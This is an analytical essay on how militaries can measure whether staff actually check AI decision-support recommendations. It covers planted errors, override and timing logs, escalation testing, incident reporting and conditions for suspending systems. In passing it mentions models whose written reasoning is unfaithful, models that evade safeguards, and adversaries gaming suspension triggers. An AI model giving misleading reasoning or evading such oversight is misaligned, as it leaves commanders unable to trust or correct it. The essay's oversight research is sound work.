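In the cases where nobody stopped a mistake, the information that could have corrected it usually existed. Aegis had the airliner's true altitude, a code that nobody had loaded might have identified the Tornado, and an analyst had noted the changes at the Minab school. Petrov and the officials who called off the boarding had no better information than these crews and staffs, but they questioned where the warning came from.

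### Errors of fact, pace and intention

Most of the real incidents began with an error of fact, such as mistaking an airliner for a fighter or ordinary cargo for nuclear components. Someone with the time and a reason to check can find the right answer.

In errors of pace, by contrast, events move too fast for people to correct mistakes. Near Karbala, by one account, a launcher fired before anybody could clear up a misunderstood order. After the Minab strike, American forces kept striking for about a week before evidence of outdated intelligence emerged. Better information would have helped in these cases only if it had come sooner or the firing had paused.

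When one side misreads the other's intentions, it has no record to check them against, and the other side may not have decided yet what it will do. The F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot radar in 2003 thought an enemy was about to shoot at him. Iran's government concluded that the shootdown of its airliner was deliberate, so an American error of fact led to a dispute about intention.

Most of the evidence on misread intentions comes from games and hypothetical cases, perhaps more because real cases are hard to document than because they are rare. Investigators can examine a wrecked aircraft, but they seldom see records of how a rival's leaders interpreted the incident.

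Planners therefore need several indicators, and they have little official help. In Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, a source familiar with military policy said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

### Do officers catch false recommendations?

The most direct indicator is the share of false recommendations that officers accept. During a real crisis nobody knows which recommendations are false, so a headquarters has to plant some. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage and recording whether screeners notice.

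Suppose, as an illustration, that two officers each see 200 recommendations, and that 10 of them are planted errors.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations accepted | 200 of 200 (100%) | 186 of 200 (93%) |
| Planted errors accepted | 10 of 10 (100%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 0 of 190 (0%) | 6 of 190 (3%) |

Officer A caught none of the errors and Officer B caught eight, but a commander who looked only at overall acceptance would think the two officers were much alike. Officer B also rejected six correct recommendations, which could be the more serious mistake. If each recommendation was to shoot at an incoming missile, Officer A would have fired on ten friendly aircraft and Officer B would have let six missiles through.

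Ten planted errors give only a rough measurement. The 95% confidence interval for the share of errors accepted is about 3% to 56% for Officer B and 69% to 100% for Officer A. The test can distinguish these two officers, but not Officer B from someone who accepts 40% of errors. With 50 planted errors and the same 20% result, Officer B's interval would narrow to about 10% to 34%.

The planted errors should resemble known failures. For a Patriot crew, an instructor could simulate a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder descending towards the battery. This drill would have shown whether crews fired when the software labelled the aircraft a missile. For a targeting staff, the instructor could include an old military site where recent images show a playground and the software raises no warning. Officials told Bloomberg after Minab that some personnel expected Maven to flag old intelligence,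 and this drill would have tested that claim.

If every officer accepts a particular error, they may lack access to the database that would expose it, and the headquarters should fix that before it retrains anyone.

Planted errors should be limited to exercises and early planning, because a false target left on a real list could get people killed. They should also be rare, because an officer who knows that one recommendation in 20 is false will check more carefully than an officer whose software has been right for months. A test with frequent errors will therefore overstate how carefully the staff normally checks.

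Overrides, the recommendations that people reject or change, are easier to count because software can log them during normal work. A rate near zero could mean the software is excellent or that nobody is checking, so the trend is more informative. If overrides fall while the workload rises, the staff may have stopped checking. A sudden increase may mean the software is operating in conditions it was not built for.

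Patriot crews in 2003 may have dismissed some false missile tracks without firing. If the Army had collected those dismissals from its 60 or so batteries each day, it might have seen that the software was mislabelling friendly aircraft before a crew shot one down. Counting dismissals would not have helped in the case of the Chinese ship, because the report's readers did not know that it contained a machine's recommendation they could reject.

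### Time per decision and strikes per reviewer

Software can also record when a recommendation appears on the screen and when an officer approves it. The share of approvals that were too quick for a proper check is more useful than the average time. Suppose that comparing old and new satellite images of a site takes at least ten minutes, and that 300 of 1,000 logged approvals took less. Then nobody compared the images for those 300 sites at that stage, and an auditor could ask whether anybody had done so earlier.

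This measure would have exposed the practice that Israeli officers described with Lavender, if they did spend about 20 seconds on each target. At Minab, it could have tested the officials' claim that a compressed schedule left too little time. It would not have caught the mistake about the Chinese ship, because the staff had time and did not use it. A crew facing a missile must act quickly, so a better measure there is how many seconds remain after the operator has understood the alarm.

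Officers who know that a headquarters is timing their reviews can leave a recommendation open without reviewing it. Review times are better evidence of actual review when the same officers also catch planted errors.

A command can watch its tempo by dividing the number of strikes planned each day by the number of reviewers on duty. If 20 reviewers were always on duty, a hypothetical figure, each would have had about 50 targets on the first day in Iran and about 20 a day after that. Planners could have made this calculation beforehand, then added reviewers, started reviewing earlier or shortened the list. It would have drawn attention to the opening attack, but not to the school. A second measure, the share of targets that nobody had checked against recent images, would have come closer to identifying the school.

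A rival that sees strikes double overnight may conclude that the attacker's aims have grown, even though the cause is software that prepares strikes faster. The command should know when its strike rate jumps and be able to explain why if a mediator asks.

### Reports that do not disclose AI use

The ship case calls for a different measure, the share of AI-assisted reports that do not disclose the AI's help. An auditor can check a sample of finished reports against the logs of the government's own chatbots. Commercial chatbots leave no such log, so the auditor should also pick a claim from each report and ask the report's author for the original document it is based on. An analyst who had relied on a chatbot to interpret a ship's manifest would then have had to produce the manifest.

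Random samples catch rare errors slowly. If one AI-assisted report in 100 contained a serious false claim, an audit of 60 reports would have only a 45% chance of finding one. Auditors would do better to trace the sources of every report that a military operation depends on, since there are far fewer of these and a mistake in one does more damage.

### Acts near a rival's known thresholds

Planners can list the places and targets that a rival has said it will defend or has reacted to before, such as early-warning radars, nuclear submarine bases, disputed waters and ships flying a nuclear power's flag. Software can then compare each proposed action with the list. The headquarters would count how many actions a week come near a listed place or target, and a senior officer would examine the evidence for each of those actions before approving it.

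The plan to board the Chinese ship would have been on such a list as soon as planners wrote down the ship's flag, and the check would have come at the start instead of just before the operation. The Vincennes' entry into Iranian waters in 1988 and the Global Hawk's route near Iran's airspace would also have qualified.

Some uses of machines, such as deception, may need their own entry. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, warned that using increasingly autonomous vessels to deceive an opponent would be possible but could be destabilising in an area as militarised as the South China Sea. A decoy boat works by making the rival misread it, and the rival could mistake it for the start of an attack.

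### When no test run escalates

Before a headquarters relies on a program, testers can run it through invented crises and count how often it recommends escalation. A test with no escalation is more reassuring the more runs it includes. If the program escalates in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that *n* independent runs will all be free of escalation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest escalation rate that the result leaves plausible. This is about 3/*n* for all but very small tests.

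If a program completes 60 test runs without escalating, the upper bound on its escalation rate is 5%. The bound falls to 1% after 300 such runs, and showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000. The true rate could be lower than these bounds, or even zero. But if it were 5%, and staff used the program 20 times in a crisis, there would be a 64% chance of at least one escalatory recommendation.

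Small studies look less conclusive by this measure. None of the four teams that lost a drone in Lin-Greenberg's games recommended a strike, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 53%. Elbaum and Panter saw no nuclear actions in the ten games in which they told a model to think about de-escalation first, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 26% of games.

The calculation also assumes that the runs resemble the situations in which staff will use the program. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played one of Payne's scenarios for 40 turns without going beyond signalling, and 300 more games of it might have ended the same way. Testers who stopped there would have reported an upper bound of 1% and missed how the model behaved under a deadline.

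Testers should therefore vary the scenario. If a program always behaves the same way within a scenario, ten runs in each of 30 scenarios count as only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound is about 10%.

### Incident reports

Regulators need records of failures as well as test results. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that armed forces document AI errors and users' mistakes the way they already document accidents. Each unit would have a responsible AI officer who kept these records and reported incidents to a higher authority.

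Mackiewicz (2026) argues in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that independent boards should investigate every AI-related failure. With more than a million people using GenAI.mil, most failures will be trivial, and there would be too many for the boards to investigate. A workable rule might require users to report any false output that reaches an order, a target list or an intelligence report that other offices have received. This rule would have covered the false report on the Chinese ship even if nobody had planned a boarding.

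American reporting duties, existing and proposed, fall mainly on suppliers. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes Pentagon contract guidance that gives a company 15 business days to respond to a written notice that its language model may have broken federal principles on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking includes factual accuracy, so a false claim about a ship's cargo might count as a violation. But the procedure exists to enforce contracts, and three weeks is too long in a crisis.

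*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand with shorter deadlines. Companies that meet certain criteria, including having Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million, would report national-security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. They would report worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding that it was material, and certify at least every 90 days that what they had told the Pentagon was still accurate.

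The bill would help the Pentagon learn about a model that evades its safeguards, but it would help less with an ordinary mistake in a headquarters. The company might never hear of such a mistake, because the analyst who believed the wrong answer would have to report it and would have a reason not to.

The Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and maintains the service's equipment, plans to log all its AI uses in a registry called CLARA, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. A registry of uses won't necessarily record failures, but the command also plans a way to capture lessons learned. President Trump ordered agencies in September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents, so anyone searching the government's records will need to use both terms.

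### Access to logs

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), propose extending the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to decision-support software. A named person in the chain of command would answer for each engagement in which AI had generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would review each AI-generated target at every stage, lawyers would review the software as a means of warfare, and the military would keep logs that include the model's reasoning in readable form.

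A model's written reasoning is the weakest part of such a log, because it may not match how the model reached its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recognise the problem and suggest that acquisition rules could require faithful reasoning and a declaration of what nobody can interpret, though suppliers may be unable to guarantee either. An investigator would learn more from the data the program received, the options it displayed, the software version and the time of each human decision. With these, the investigator could work out how often people overrode the program and how long they took to decide, and could rerun the program to see whether it gives the same advice.

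Someone outside the headquarters also needs access to the logs. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, Democratic Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to give inspectors general, who audit government departments from within, unrestricted access to the Minab and Chinese ship cases. The senators relied on press reports and did not independently establish what had gone wrong. An inspector with the logs could probably determine whether Maven recommended the school, which months of anonymous briefings have not done.

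An inspector's findings help only if someone acts on them. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general published an evaluation of the department's programme for reducing civilian harm. Crow and Warren, two Democrats in Congress, cited it in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, objecting that staff had left their posts across the department.

### Independent tests

The Pentagon's operational testing directorate is the closest thing to an independent examiner of American weapons, and outsiders can now see less of its work. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Defense News, 2026) reports that only people with a Defense Department access card can open the office's annual reports, which the law requires it to publish online. Members of Congress still receive the reports, but researchers do not, and neither do allied planners without a card, who may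 have to fly beside these weapons.

Congress has called for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more testing before that framework is ready, including on simulated military ranges where testers put software under time pressure and in situations prone to escalation. These conditions changed GPT-5.2's play in Payne's games.

Probasco and colleagues distinguish software predictions that follow from physical laws, such as how a warhead's fragments will spread, from predictions about people. Testers can check the first kind much more thoroughly, because they can fire the warhead and measure the result but cannot restage a border clash to see what the rival would have done. Research has found that few tactical or operational models of the second kind have been adequately validated. Commanders still use them to organise a decision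 and challenge assumptions, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats the output as a forecast.

Testing also needs to be repeated, because suppliers update models and units change staff. Probasco and colleagues propose examining the operators of systems involved in lethal operations, regularly certifying the units that use decision-support software, and sharing performance data with outside analysts. The certification could include planted errors, and the Army could start with the units that use Maven.

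The Pentagon office that should coordinate such work is struggling. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office found 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan unfinished in April 2026. The department's responsible-AI working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that gap. The auditors recommended a formal charter and enough staff.

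The six guidelines the Pentagon set out in 2021 are also easy to set aside. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, called them "a memo" rather than a department instruction, according to KJZZ.

### Conditions for suspending a system

In 2003 the Air Force suddenly ordered Patriot units not to fire without its authorisation, which left the coalition almost without missile defence. After the Minab strike, no rule required any pause. If commanders agree in advance on the conditions for stopping, they can choose a narrower measure and prepare a fallback.

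Probasco and colleagues come closest to this when they recommend that commanders specify the time, place and context in which staff may use decision-support software, and prepare to change its settings as risks change. That is a rule for switching a system on. A rule for restricting it could use the indicators above. As an invented example, a headquarters might stop using a program's target rankings, while keeping its maps and search tools, if any of the following happened:

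- a false output had reached an order or a target list;
- officers had accepted more than a fifth of the planted errors in their last exercise;
- the number of strikes per reviewer had doubled within a week;
- the supplier had changed the model and nobody had repeated the tests.

The exact numbers would matter less than agreeing on them before a crisis, when nobody has an operation to protect. The decision should also belong to someone whose job does not depend on the number of strikes. The officers running the opening attack on Iran had orders for an overwhelming assault, and few people in that position would volunteer to slow it.

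Suspending the software also risks escalation. A staff that loses it in the middle of a crisis may misjudge what the rival is doing. A rival that learned the conditions for suspension could try to trigger them, for example by feeding the software false signals until it made a public mistake. Restricting one function at a time limits both dangers. Practising without the software also limits them and maintains the staff's skills.

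### Hidden thresholds and the cost of checking

Planners can list only the rival thresholds they know about. Governments bluff about what they will defend, stay silent about things they would fight for, and may not know their own thresholds. After Iran shot down a Global Hawk drone in 2019, the United States called off its retaliatory strikes at the last minute, so even a perfectly informed Iranian planner could not have said beforehand whether shooting down the drone would lead to an attack. Changes in a rival's alert levels or a refusal to answer the hotline can reveal that an act has crossed a threshold, but only after the act.

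Exercises also differ from war. Probasco and colleagues warn that AI tends to fail in settings unlike those in its training data, and that data on combat is scarce. People also act differently in exercises, because nobody expects to die and most participants suspect that something unusual is about to happen. Konaev and colleagues recommended studying trust between people and machines under operational conditions and different levels of stress. Until such studies exist, a result such as Officer B's 20% is better for comparing units, or the same unit before and after training, than for predicting how many errors a unit will accept in a war.

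Most warnings from these indicators will be false alarms because the dangerous event is rare. The base-rate calculation for Patriot alarms in Iraq in 2003 gave the same result for the same reason. A headquarters that investigates every quick approval will waste much of its effort and may start to ignore the results.

The time required depends on the method. With 20 reviewers on duty all day and 1,000 targets, adding 50 planted errors would take about 24 of their 480 working hours, or 5%. A second independent review of every target would double the work. Logging takes the reviewers almost no time, although somebody has to read the logs.

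A crew with a minute to decide about a missile cannot do any of this during the engagement, and has to rely on exercises beforehand and an honest review afterwards. A staff planning to board a ship has much more time, and asking the analyst for the manifest and a specialist to read it might have taken an afternoon.
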